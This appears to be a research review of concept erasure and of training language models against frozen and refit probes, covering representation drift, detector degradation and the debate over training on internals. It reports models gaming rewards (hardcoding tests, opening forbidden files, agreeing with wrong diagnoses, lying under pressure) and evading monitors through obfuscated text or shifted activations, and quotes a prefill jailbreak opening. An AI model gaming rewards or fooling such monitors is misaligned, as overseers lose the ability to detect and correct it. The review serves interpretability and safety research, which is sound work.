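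Another approach carries nullspace projection over to neural probes. *Shielded Representations* (2023) takes the probe's score *f*(h), which is zero when the probe is undecided, and updates each activation by

h ← h − f(h) ∇f(h) / |∇f(h)|²

For a linear probe without a constant term, ∇f is *w* and the update is ordinary nullspace projection. For a neural probe, the gradient's direction can differ between activations, so the update doesn't delete a whole dimension. Each round still targets only the current probe.

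Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear probe from reading a concept without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the activation holds the concept in encrypted form, so even finding it would be infeasible.

### Matching whole distributions

Later methods stopped playing against particular probes and tried to make the classes' distributions the same. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), Saillenfest and Lemberger look for an orthogonal projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, between the classes. Its square is

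MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

where *x* and *x′* are independent draws from one class, *y* and *y′* are draws from the other, and *k* is a kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

For the activations (a, a·z) and a Gaussian kernel of width σ, the formula gives (1 − exp(−2/σ²))². At σ = 1 this is 0.75, so the measure detects the concept even though the means are equal. At σ = 10 it is 0.0004, which the noise of a finite sample could easily hide. Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore combine five widths. A projection could remove the concept here by keeping only the first coordinate, *a*, which is independent of *z*.

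Saillenfest and Lemberger's projection often left a linear signal behind, so they got better results by first equalising the class means with a version of LEACE. On GloVe, a neural probe's accuracy for gender then fell from 100% to 51.8%. Removing race from tweets worked less well. With only 15 dimensions left, the probe still predicted race correctly 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. The method needs fixed activations and concepts with separate classes. They suspect that a linear projection is too limited for concepts like race in this dataset.

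In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, replaced the projection with an autoencoder. An encoder turns the activation into a code, and a decoder reconstructs the activation from the code and the concept label. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a kernel measure of the dependence between code and concept. As in the information penalty of 2018, the decoder receives the label, so the code doesn't need to contain the concept.

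They prove that the code keeps everything except the concept if:

1. The concept and one other factor determine the activation, and different combinations of the two never give the same activation.
2. The other factor is independent of the concept.
3. The decoder reconstructs every activation exactly.
4. The code is independent of the concept in the whole population, not only in the training sample.

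The fourth condition already assumes strict removal of the concept, so the theorem shows only that nothing else is lost. It doesn't show that training removes the concept, and Simai and colleagues say their training may not meet these conditions. The second condition is also doubtful for biographies, because some professions employ far more women than men.

Both methods were tested on BERT's activations for the biographies. The gender accuracies come from neural probes, and always guessing "male" is right about 54% of the time.

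| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Autoencoder | About 56% | About 74% |

The autoencoder preserved much more information about professions at a similar level of gender accuracy. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the two groups used different probes. Simai and colleagues trained each gender probe three times and kept the highest accuracy, which makes the test stricter, but they also reported the best of five autoencoders. On activations from a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model, gender accuracy was still about 63%.

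Other probes sometimes found more than a neural probe did. For race in tweets on the mention task, the neural probe reached 52.9% and a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%. Simai and colleagues then tested for any dependence between code and concept without fitting a probe. They compared the measured dependence with its values after shuffling the labels, and repeated the test on 20 separate samples. If the code were independent of race, about one test in 20 would detect a dependence by chance. None of the tests detected one with 1,000 tweets per sample, but 4 did with 2,000 and 13 did with 5,000. The autoencoder had made race much harder to detect but had not removed it.

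The edited activations may also be unusable for the model that produced them. When Simai and colleagues passed the final activations of Qwen2.5-7B through the autoencoder as it generated text, the text became unusable, even when the concept was left unchanged. A larger autoencoder code reduced the problem. Small reconstruction errors that hardly affect a profession classifier can accumulate as a language model generates successive tokens.

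### A constraint during training

All these edits act on networks after training has finished. If a linear edit stays in place while the network trains, the earlier layers can adapt to it, for example by producing activations like (a, a·z), which LEACE would leave unchanged.

Belrose and colleagues propose building concept scrubbing into training, but leave open whether gradient descent would "circumvent" it with such a nonlinear encoding.

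## 2024–2026: language models trained against a probe that stays fixed

A frozen probe is the simplest test of whether training circumvents a constraint on activations. Its boundary is fixed, so a model can avoid the penalty by re-encoding the concept, and a linear re-encoding is enough. In the earlier toy game, training against a frozen probe only pushed the two classes further apart in the opposite direction, where a fresh probe would have separated them easily. If language models respond the same way, a probe fitted after training should still detect the concept.

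The first experiments mainly tested whether training against a probe could change a model's behaviour. In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman penalised a linear probe's score to reduce sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Wehner and Fritz, in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, also fitted new probes after training.

### Toxic replies from Gemma-3-1B

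Wehner and Fritz used the base version of Google's Gemma-3-1B because the version tuned to follow instructions rarely wrote toxic text. They had it respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million public comments, and labelled each response with a separate text classifier. Their probes were logistic regressions on the layer-20 activation, averaged over all tokens of the response, and each was trained on its own 500 examples. The probes' directions differed considerably, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

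They compared two kinds of training. In supervised training, the model learned to predict 10,000 comments from the collection. Learning from toxic comments makes a model more toxic, so the loss also included the probe's estimate of the probability of toxicity, as a penalty meant to limit this. The gradient passed through the frozen probe.

For preference training, Wehner and Fritz generated five responses to each prompt with the original model and used the probe to pick the least and most toxic. Training then raised the probability of the least toxic response relative to the most toxic one. The probe had scored all responses before training began, so the model could not improve its score by changing its activations. For comparison, they also used the text classifier to pick the responses.

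The table shows the results, with AUROC for the probes. The held-out probes predate the training but were not used in it. Before training, 22–23% of responses were toxic.

| Training | Toxic responses | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes in turn | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
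| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

After supervised training against one probe, that probe detected toxicity slightly less well than in the run without a penalty, but newly fitted probes detected it slightly better. Linear probes could therefore still read toxicity from the model, and its direction had changed somewhat at most. Wehner and Fritz conclude that training against several probes adds little when researchers can fit a new one afterwards.

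The penalty was a weak test, though, because it lowered the share of toxic responses only from 38% to 35%. In a separate comparison with ten probes used in turn, a penalty a thousand times heavier lowered the share only from 37% to 34%. AUROC may also miss part of the effect, because Wehner and Fritz suspect that training lowered the scores of toxic and harmless responses together, so the old probes would need a new threshold.

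The lowest value for fresh probes, 0.770, comes from a model that never trained against a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training preserves whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones, so it preserves the probe's features only if the probe was used to choose between them. A simpler possible explanation is that a probe is harder to fit and evaluate when there are few toxic responses, and training with the text classifier left the fewest. The fresh probes probably had too little data, because they did worse than the held-out ones here even though a new linear probe could in principle have the same weights as the old one. Each condition also ran only once, and the toxicity rates come from 100 responses, so 14% and 15% differ by a single response.

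### Representations that drift on their own

Ordinary training can weaken a probe even without pressure to evade it. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, using a coding task that invites reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. The model has to write a Python function and can see the test case that decides its score, so it can pass by hardcoding the expected answer. A small penalty on length makes hardcoding the most rewarding strategy.

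They trained models on the task with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward included a penalty from a deception probe. This training can produce an honest model or one that evades the probe in one of two ways. With an "obfuscated policy", the model still hacks but writes text that the probe misjudges, typically by adding a justification for the hack. With "obfuscated activations", the model's internal representation changes so that deceptive text no longer triggers the probe. The two can be told apart by running the text through the original model, where text from an obfuscated policy still gets a low deception score but text that relies on changed activations does not.

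The activations changed even in runs without a probe penalty, and adding the penalty didn't make the change larger. After reinforcement learning, the AUROC of general deception probes on this task fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The models also said hardcoding was acceptable more often, in 45–65% of responses after training compared with 10–40% before. They may have come to represent hardcoding as honest behaviour.

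A fresh probe fitted on examples of hardcoding from the task itself still had an AUROC of 1.00, so the concept "this code is hardcoded" remained linearly readable. However, it no longer lay along the general deception direction. Refitting the general deception probes on the trained model did not help, because their examples came from other situations. A fresh probe is therefore a fair test only if its examples contain the behaviour in question.

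All four models that Taufeeque and colleagues tested could still learn to solve the task honestly when training combined a strong KL anchor with a large enough probe penalty. These honest models passed as many tests as models trained without any incentive to hack. The anchor works because hardcoded answers and elaborate excuses are both unlikely under the original model. Refitting the probe during training had little effect on how often models ended up honest or on the kind of evasion they learned.

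### Whether a reward penalty can move activations

Taufeeque and colleagues also argue mathematically that a probe penalty in the reward encourages only obfuscated policies. Let R be the reward for the task, p the probe's score and λ the weight of the penalty. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model's weights move along

E[ (R − λp) ∇ log π(text) ]

The probe's score enters only as a number, so the second term in Fel and colleagues' formula, the gradient through the probe, is missing.

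For example, if we rotate all of a model's activations and adjust the weights that use them to cancel the rotation, every text keeps its probability, but a probe fitted before the rotation no longer works. Because log π stays the same, the expression above never pushes the model towards such a rotation, whereas a gradient through the probe would.

The argument rules out direct pressure on the activations, but a penalty can still affect them indirectly, because updates that favour low-scoring answers also change the activations. Long training also gives rare evasions more chances to occur. If one answer in 10,000 hacks the task without triggering the probe, a run of 400 steps with 256 answers each would contain about ten, and training would reinforce them all.

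*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports training of exactly this size and reaches the opposite conclusion from Taufeeque and colleagues. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could either solve or cheat on by redefining the function that runs the tests. Unlike in the earlier task, no length penalty favoured the hack. They ran every experiment with ten random seeds, which mainly determine the order of the problems.

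They measured what they call representation drift. For the same text,

drift = probe score on the trained model − probe score on the original model

If a hack scores 0.8 on the original model's activations and 0.5 on the trained model's, the drift is −0.3. Because the text is the same, the difference must come from the activations.

| Examples used to fit the probe | Seeds in training | Drift | 95% confidence interval |
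|---|---|---|---|
| Other tasks | All ten | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
| Three unmonitored runs on this task | The same three | 0.0 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Three unmonitored runs on this task | Seven new ones | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |

The last two rows use the same probe, which prevented drift only when the model saw the problems in the same order as in the runs that supplied the probe's examples. Wong and colleagues conclude that a probe has to fit the particular training run very closely to prevent evasion. Building such a probe would first require a complete run without monitoring, which they consider too expensive for most large-scale training.

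Wong and colleagues state that ordinary reward penalties are enough to make representations shift, contrary to *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Attributing the shift to the penalty requires comparing it with the drift in runs without a penalty, and they give no figure for that drift alongside these results. If representations shift just as far without a penalty, the shift of −0.32 doesn't contradict *The Obfuscation Atlas*.

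Other results from the same experiments suggest that the penalty causes the drift. When Wong and colleagues left flagged answers out of the training instead of penalising them, there was no drift, although some of these models still learned to hack. If drift were only a by-product of learning to hack, it should have appeared in those models too. On the seven new seeds, the activations shifted even though the probe largely suppressed hacking. Drift also tended to be greater when the penalty made up a larger part of the reward, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.24) and accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

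The two findings are compatible if drift has more than one cause. Representations can change simply because the model learns a new task, and under some conditions a penalty can add to this change even without a direct gradient. Whether it does may depend partly on which model the probe is applied to. Wong and colleagues applied their probe to the model being trained, whereas many earlier experiments used a frozen copy, so the penalty couldn't reward changes in the trained model's activations.

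Gupta and Jenner found in 2025 that probes that combine a text's tokens by attention or by taking a maximum resisted evasion better than standard linear probes. Wong and colleagues used probes that relied on both attention and maxima, but the activations still shifted.

Their results show how far the old probe's score moved, but they don't show how well a new probe would do on the finished model. A drift of −0.32 could mean a shifted boundary, a new direction or a nonlinear encoding. Of these, only a nonlinear encoding would be a problem for a linear probe fitted afterwards.

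### Mistakes that stay the same

Early in training, the models got past the probe by finding hacks that it misjudged even on the original model's activations, which corresponds to an obfuscated policy. The activations shifted only once hacking had become common, so drift also does not explain how the models first got past it. Most runs that used a penalty from the probe fitted on other tasks ended in hacking.

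A frozen probe makes the same mistake whenever it is given the same kind of text, so training can teach the model to exploit that mistake. Wong and colleagues compared such a probe with an artificial detector that output the correct labels with a random share flipped. At 70% or 90% accuracy, this detector did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because its mistakes followed no pattern.

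Their reward scheme shows why 90% can be enough. An answer earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and a flag costs 3 points. A hack always passes, so its expected reward is

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, and the detector wrongly flags one in ten:

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest attempts therefore score higher. But if the model finds a kind of hack that a real probe always misses, that hack gets the full 3.5 points, regardless of the probe's average accuracy before training.

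With a heavier penalty, proportional to the probe's score and given twice the weight of a correct answer, 40% of runs degenerated into producing only wrong answers with low probe scores. Leaving out flagged answers avoided drift but discouraged hacking less. Wong and colleagues combined this method with a more sensitive threshold and easier problems in two other settings. In medical chats, where the hack was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, it lowered hacking by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of training without the loophole. In short biographies, where the hack was to invent facts, it lowered hacking by only 9 points. The biography probe had caught 68% of hacks in its training data but caught only about 30% of those that emerged as hacking increased.

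### Monitors that degrade without taking part

A probe that was not used in training may still be an unreliable check on the result, because a new way of writing that fools one detector can also fool others. Wong and colleagues trained some models against a language model that judged their answers, and this judge's accuracy on the first three seeds fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges that were not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

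A later experiment tested whether this also happens between language-model judges and probes. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the coding task from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, with a penalty from either a judge or a linear probe, and tracked all the detectors not used for the penalty. They applied the probes to a frozen copy of the original model, so a drop in a probe's performance meant the text itself had changed.

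They distinguished two kinds of failure. A detector is evaded if hacks get lower suspicion scores than before, and degraded if it becomes worse at separating hacks from honest answers. They measured the separation by d′, the distance between the average scores of the two groups in standard deviations. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

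where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A detector that gives every answer a lower score can be evaded without being degraded, and a new threshold repairs it.

Training against a weak judge tended to degrade the probes, and training against a probe degraded the judges, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. Training against a strong judge improved most other detectors. These effects varied widely between runs, and detectors also degraded slightly in runs without a penalty. The models evaded the detectors more consistently than they degraded them.

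In one run against a weak judge, the model began to assert hundreds of times that its code was perfect. This completely fooled the weak judges, but a strong judge treated honest answers as suspicious too, because they contained the same assertions. The strong judge's d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, equivalent to AUROC falling from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes also stopped distinguishing hacks from honest code.

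The size of these effects is uncertain because the experiments used one model, one task and few runs per condition. Still, the effects weaken the assumption that a detector stays reliable merely because nobody trained against it. A fresh probe avoids part of this problem because it is trained on the finished model's texts. But if training has led the model to produce texts that a judge mislabels, a probe that gets its labels from that judge will learn the same mistakes.

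### The dispute over training on internals

Many researchers object to any use of probes in training. The objection became prominent through work on written reasoning rather than activations. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) described using one language model to monitor another's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Penalising suspicious thoughts didn't stop most of the misbehaviour, and the reasoning no longer revealed the intent behind it.

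In response, Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, proposed a general rule that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on the process that produced it or on a tool that analyses this process. Developers use such tools to find out when a model is misbehaving, and training on them makes them fail when they are most needed. Mowshowitz cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Training against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours aligned thoughts, but it also favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

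The rule is hard to follow strictly. Mowshowitz points out that using a monitor's findings in any way that affects a model applies some pressure, even if the findings never enter the reward. This applies to fresh probes too. If developers discard every model that a fresh probe flags and train another, they are selecting for models that pass the probe.

Nanda, like Wong and colleagues, considers training against interpretability tools an important subject for research. The argument is that all training relies on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and that some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, may be easier to specify through a model's internals. Experiments are needed to establish whether training against the tools ruins them, and the results may differ between linear probes, nonlinear probes and other methods. If gradient descent takes the easiest route, training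 can work even when evasion is possible, as long as evading the probe is harder than learning the intended behaviour.

Critics reply that the argument leaves out the need for an independent check. Developers who train on outputs can still inspect the reasoning or the activations for signs of misbehaviour. If they also train on the activations and then stop seeing misbehaviour, they can't tell whether it is gone. Some critics also worry that companies would adopt a useful method before anyone had shown that the detectors still work after training.

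Refitting made even some supporters of the research cautious. Training against a frozen probe targets one direction, and they expected that a new probe fitted afterward would probably work. If the probe is refit every hundred steps or so, the training targets each new direction in turn. This pushes the model to make the concept unreadable to any probe of that kind, and they predicted that continued refitting would eventually make probing impossible. They also expected refitting to make the training more effective.

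Others doubted that refitting adds this risk. They argued that if the model has so far responded only by moving the concept to another direction, it will probably do the same after the next refit, and a new probe will find the concept again. On this view, refitting at every step might make it safe to pass the gradient through the probe, because no evasion would last long enough to be rewarded.

Researchers also disagreed about whether training through a probe's gradient is more dangerous than reinforcement learning against the probe. The gradient might defeat a frozen probe quickly but leave other probes working, while reinforcement learning might find evasions more slowly but ones that work against many probes. Experiments with frozen probes alone can't show which prediction holds when the probe is refit. Testing that requires training the same model against both frozen and refit probes,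 as Libon and colleagues did.

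## 2026: language models trained against a probe refit at every step

Some researchers had predicted that repeated refitting would make a concept unreadable to any probe. Others expected the model only to keep moving the concept to new directions. Libon and colleagues ran a first test of both predictions by training the same models against frozen, continuously updated and retrained probes. A shorter workshop version, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, reports the same comparison.

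They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that rates from 0 to 1 how much usable harmful help an answer gives. From each run they considered only the checkpoints that retained at least 95% of the original model's performance on general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Of these, they kept the one with the lowest harmfulness score on 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and then tested it on 40 other harmful prompts. In a second version of the test, called a prefill attack, the model had to continue an answer that already began "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide:".

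| Training | Mistral, direct | Mistral, prefilled | Llama, direct | Llama, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe, continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Linear probe, retrained | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Sixteen-part detector, frozen | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Sixteen-part detector, continuously updated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
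| Sixteen-part detector, retrained | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Preference training, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

The last row is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Meta's original Llama, with its refusals intact, scores 0.09 on direct requests but 0.59 on prefilled ones. Training against the refit detectors therefore protected the model far better than ordinary safety training did when an answer already had a harmful opening. Libon and colleagues caution that their attacks were not designed to defeat a model trained this way.

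### Why the frozen probe is easy to satisfy

With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero while harmfulness on the JailbreakBench prompts stayed above 0.40 in every run. The average scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together until the harmful average crossed the boundary, but the two classes remained separable.

Shifting all activations by the same amount can evade a frozen probe, but not one that is refit. Suppose, for example, that harmful answers score 1 and harmless ones −1. The penalty max(0, 1 + z), where z is the score, is then 2 for harmful answers and 0 for harmless ones. If the model shifts its activations so that every score drops by 2, the scores become −1 and −3, and both penalties are zero. With a frozen probe, they stay at zero. Refitting the probe moves its boundary back to the midpoint between the classes, which restores the original scores and the penalty of 2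 for harmful answers.

A model can gain a lasting benefit against a refit probe in only two ways. It can make harmful and harmless activations so similar that no probe of this kind separates them, or it can write answers that the current probe correctly classifies as benign. The trained models' behaviour and the success of fresh probes suggest that the models mostly did the second.

How the penalty changes what the model writes is less obvious, because its gradient acts on the layer-19 activations of text already written. The later layers compute the next token from these activations, so pushing them away from the harmful side can also change how the answer continues. Repeated pushes against the current harmfulness direction may disturb that computation more than a uniform shift, which may leave it largely intact. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't test it separately.

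Over training, the refit probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees from their starting direction. The angle alone is weak evidence that the concept was completely reorganised. Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.25 (an angle of about 76 degrees), even though they were all fitted to one unchanged model. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many quite different directions can separate the same two classes.

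### Fewer harmful answers, but hardly any refusals

A language model sorted the answers into categories. Under continuous updating, the answers that replaced harmful compliance were mainly of three kinds. In soft refusals, the model reinterprets the request as something harmless, as with the bomb and the fajitas. In pseudo-compliance, it appears to obey but leaves out anything usable. Asked for a script that secretly mines cryptocurrency on someone's computer, the trained Llama wrote plausible-looking code that called functions such as "startMining" without implementing any mining. The third kind is disrupted text, such as the response to a request for fake customer reviews, which was an opening sentence followed by the numbers from 1 to 61.

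Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers at the selected checkpoints, which is unsurprising because nothing in the loss describes a refusal. The workshop version emphasises the soft refusals and calls them natural in its title. The full paper adds that disrupted text accounts for a large share of answers, particularly in Mistral. StrongREJECT gives low scores to both disrupted text and sensible refusals, so a score of 0.01 doesn't mean the model handles harmful requests well.

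The damage was mostly limited to harmful requests. The selected checkpoints refused at most 6% of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous. They also kept their general abilities, because the selection rule required it.

Libon and colleagues also tried to undo the training. They first applied the procedure that had removed Llama's refusals, which searches for directions associated with refusing and deletes them. It raised the original Llama's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed that of the continuously updated checkpoints by only −0.03 to +0.07. These models rarely refuse, so there was little refusal behaviour to delete. Harmfulness rose by 0.18 to 0.22 in three of the four checkpoints from the retrained regime.

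Ordinary fine-tuning was much more effective. The Llama trained against the continuously updated sixteen-part probe scored 0.09 before fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations and 0.83 afterward. The original Llama stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The conversations contained no instructions for causing harm, so training against the probe must have suppressed such answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

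### Honesty in a reasoning model

The second experiment used Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The researchers fitted dishonesty probes on examples from Liars' Bench in which a model had been instructed to lie. They penalised the scores at sixteen layers at once (layers 20 to 35) and trained for 30 updates.

They tested honesty on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that first asks a model plainly what it believes and then pressures it to say something else. An answer counts as honest if it doesn't contradict the stated belief. For example, the untrained Qwen agreed that *Tyrannosaurus rex* existed, but when a user demanded an article exposing the dinosaur as a hoax, it made up whistleblowers and hidden records. After training against the sixteen-part detector, it replied that the claim was unfounded and described the fossil evidence.

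The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe, 0.70 with the nonlinear sixteen-part detector, and 0.75 with a sixteen-part detector with linear features. General abilities stayed close to their original level. The answers remained coherent and on topic, unlike in the harmfulness runs.

The improvement is too large to be noise, but the order of the detectors is uncertain because 0.70 and 0.75 differ by only five answers. The researchers also chose each checkpoint by its score on these 100 prompts, which tends to inflate the reported scores. The harmfulness results don't have this problem because the researchers used different prompts for selection and for the final test.

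### The small effect of a larger detector

On Mistral, Libon and colleagues varied the number of probes in the nonlinear detector from 1 to 64, and the trade-offs between harmfulness and general ability overlapped almost completely. Only the version with 64 probes did slightly better, and a single linear probe was comparable. This suggests that the detector's capacity did not decide the outcome, since a larger detector should then have changed behaviour more or made the concept harder to detect.

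Whether the detector was refit mattered far more than its size. At the selected checkpoints, the continuously updated sixteen-part detector beat the linear probe on both models. In the retrained regime, the order reversed on Llama, where the linear probe led to a harmfulness score of 0.10 and the sixteen-part detector to 0.22.

This comparison doesn't show what a strong nonlinear adversary would do. In the continuously updated regime, each refit of the sixteen-part detector lasted only 500 steps and kept its nonlinear feature map frozen, so the detector could recombine its original features but not learn new ones. Each refit of the linear probe lasted 2,000 steps, with nothing frozen.

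### Why the concept stays readable

In the continuously updated runs, linear probes fitted from scratch at the selected checkpoints detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the two original models. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Training against the nonlinear detector lowered AUROC slightly more than training against a linear probe, but the largest drop was 0.03.

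These figures are the best over all layers, so readability may be lower at the layer where the penalty applied. The workshop version reports that a fresh probe still separates the classes at every layer. The full paper qualifies this, noting that some later layers became harder to read in the retrained regime.

In the adversarial games of 2014 to 2016, a successful encoder reduced the best detector to chance. Here the penalty fell, but fresh probes still worked. This is possible because the probe and the model are no longer scored on the same texts. Each refit minimises the probe's errors on a fixed set of BeaverTails answers that other models wrote, while the penalty applies to answers that the trained model writes itself. If the model stops writing harmful answers, the penalty falls, and the probe can still classify the BeaverTails answers as well as before.

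For the same reason, a high AUROC shows only that the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text when it processes text that someone else wrote. A probe might still miss harm in the trained model's own answers if the model had learned to represent those differently. Libon and colleagues repeated the measurement on other datasets, including the prompts used in fine-tuning, but the original model wrote the answers to those prompts. The largest drop for harmfulness there was from 0.97 to 0.91, in the Mistral model trained against the sixteen-part detector.

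The dishonesty probes separated instructed lies from honest answers almost perfectly, but on answers to MASK prompts their AUROC was only 0.73 in the original Qwen and 0.69 to 0.72 after training. They were therefore fairly poor at detecting the kind of lie on which the trained models had improved. A model that planned to deceive without being told to might differ even more from the probes' training examples, so their score of 0.99 on instructed lies is weak evidence that they would detect it.

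The linear probe was also trained for far more steps than the model. Over a harmfulness run, the probe received 100,000 fitting steps, while the model received 50 updates based on 800 answers in total. Each refit should therefore have brought the probe close to its optimum, which prevents the circling seen in the toy game. But 50 updates also gave the model little time to build an encoding that linear probes can't read. The results contradict the prediction that refitting would soon make probing impossible. They don't show whether longer or stronger training would eventually do so.

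### Suppressing a reward hack with and without the gradient

Libon and colleagues always passed the gradient through the probe. Fel and colleagues compared this with using the probe's score only as a reward, first on a task that invites cheating.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt states an interval that contains the target. A separate file contains the exact number, but the prompt forbids opening it. A correct solution after *n* attempts earns

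r = 0.8 + 0.2 / n

so the reward is 1 for solving at the first attempt and 0.9 for needing two. Knowing the target in advance therefore pays. There is also a permitted way to find it, because the target is always the lowest number in the interval. Fel and colleagues count every solution reached without opening the file as honest, including those that exploit this regularity.

Their penalty used a direction at layer 19, obtained in one of two ways. One was a logistic probe fitted on the original model's permitted and forbidden file accesses. The other was the difference between the average activations for honest and cheating solutions to unrelated programming tasks. The score of an attempt is its highest projection on this direction over all tokens, which we can call *M*. For each group of 32 attempts, they standardised the scores and subtracted them from the reward:

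s = (M − group average) / group standard deviation

r′ = r − λ s

With λ at its full value of 0.4, an attempt that scores one standard deviation above the group average loses 0.4 points. Standardising also prevents the model from reducing the penalty by shifting all its activations, as it did in the frozen-probe experiment. If two attempts have scores of 3 and 1, their standardised scores are 1 and −1, and they remain 1 and −1 if a shift lowers the raw scores to −1 and −3. The strength λ shrinks when the rewards within a group are similar and reaches zero when they are equal, so the penalty applies only while some attempts earn higher rewards than others.

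Without a penalty, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty on a random direction made no difference. Leaving out the cheating attempts instead of penalising them prevented the hack in only one of three runs. Every penalty based on the learned directions suppressed the cheating within about ten updates, and by the end of training the models solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly.

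The models behaved equally well with and without the gradient, but the original probe's accuracy differed greatly between the two. The table shows balanced accuracy after 150 updates, measured on a fixed set of texts from the original model. Guessing would score 0.5.

| How the score enters training | Original probe | Fresh linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.98 | – |
| With gradient through the probe | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
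| All other variants | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

The gradient had therefore changed the model's encoding of the concept so much that the old probe was almost useless, while a new probe worked as well as the original had at the start. The new probe's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the old one's, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 in the other runs.

The smaller drop, to between 0.87 and 0.90, is relevant to the disagreement between *The Obfuscation Atlas* and Wong and colleagues. One of the variants with this smaller drop computed the score with a different, larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, whose weights never changed. The penalty therefore could not reward changes in the trained model's activations, yet the old probe still became less accurate. Some drift must come from learning the task itself, and the gradient through the probe adds much more.

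The trained behaviour also carried over to a new task, a chess environment where a forbidden file contained the best move. The untrained model opened the file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on Countdown, it opened the file in 99%. The models trained with a penalty opened the file in at most 0.4%, although they had never trained on chess. Those penalised through their own activations solved 48% to 60% of the puzzles honestly, and those scored by the separate model solved 71% honestly.

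### The harmlessness experiment repeated with a reward

Fel and colleagues then returned to the Mistral and Llama models from the harmfulness experiment, using the same data and KL anchor. They reran the original method, which refits the probe and passes the gradient through it, and compared it with a penalty that used the probe's score only as a reward.

For the reward, they replaced the probe with the difference between the average activations on harmful answers and on safe answers. This direction follows how activations change with the concept and, as in the earlier example with unequal noise, can differ considerably from the best probe's direction. They computed the difference either on the model being trained, refitting the direction after every update, or on a frozen copy of the original model.

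Each token is charged for the harm in the text that follows it. If *z* is the harm score, the charge for token *t* is

G_t = z_t + γ z_{t+1} + γ² z_{t+2} + …

With γ = 0.5, most of a token's penalty comes from the token itself and the next one or two. Values of γ near 1 worked worse, especially when an answer began with a prefilled opening, because they spread the penalty over the whole start of the answer instead of concentrating it on the words that turned the answer harmful.

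The table shows the selected Mistral checkpoints. "Safe requests answered" refers to harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Only checkpoints that answered at least 80% of these were eligible for selection.

| Training | Harmfulness | Harmfulness, prefilled | Safe requests answered | Original probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.81 | 98% | 0.87 |
| DPO | 0.25 | 0.55 | 92% | 0.86 |
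| Refit probe, gradient through it | 0.16 | 0.21 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Refit difference of means, as reward | 0.01 | 0.05 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Difference of means on a frozen copy, as reward | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% | 0.84 |

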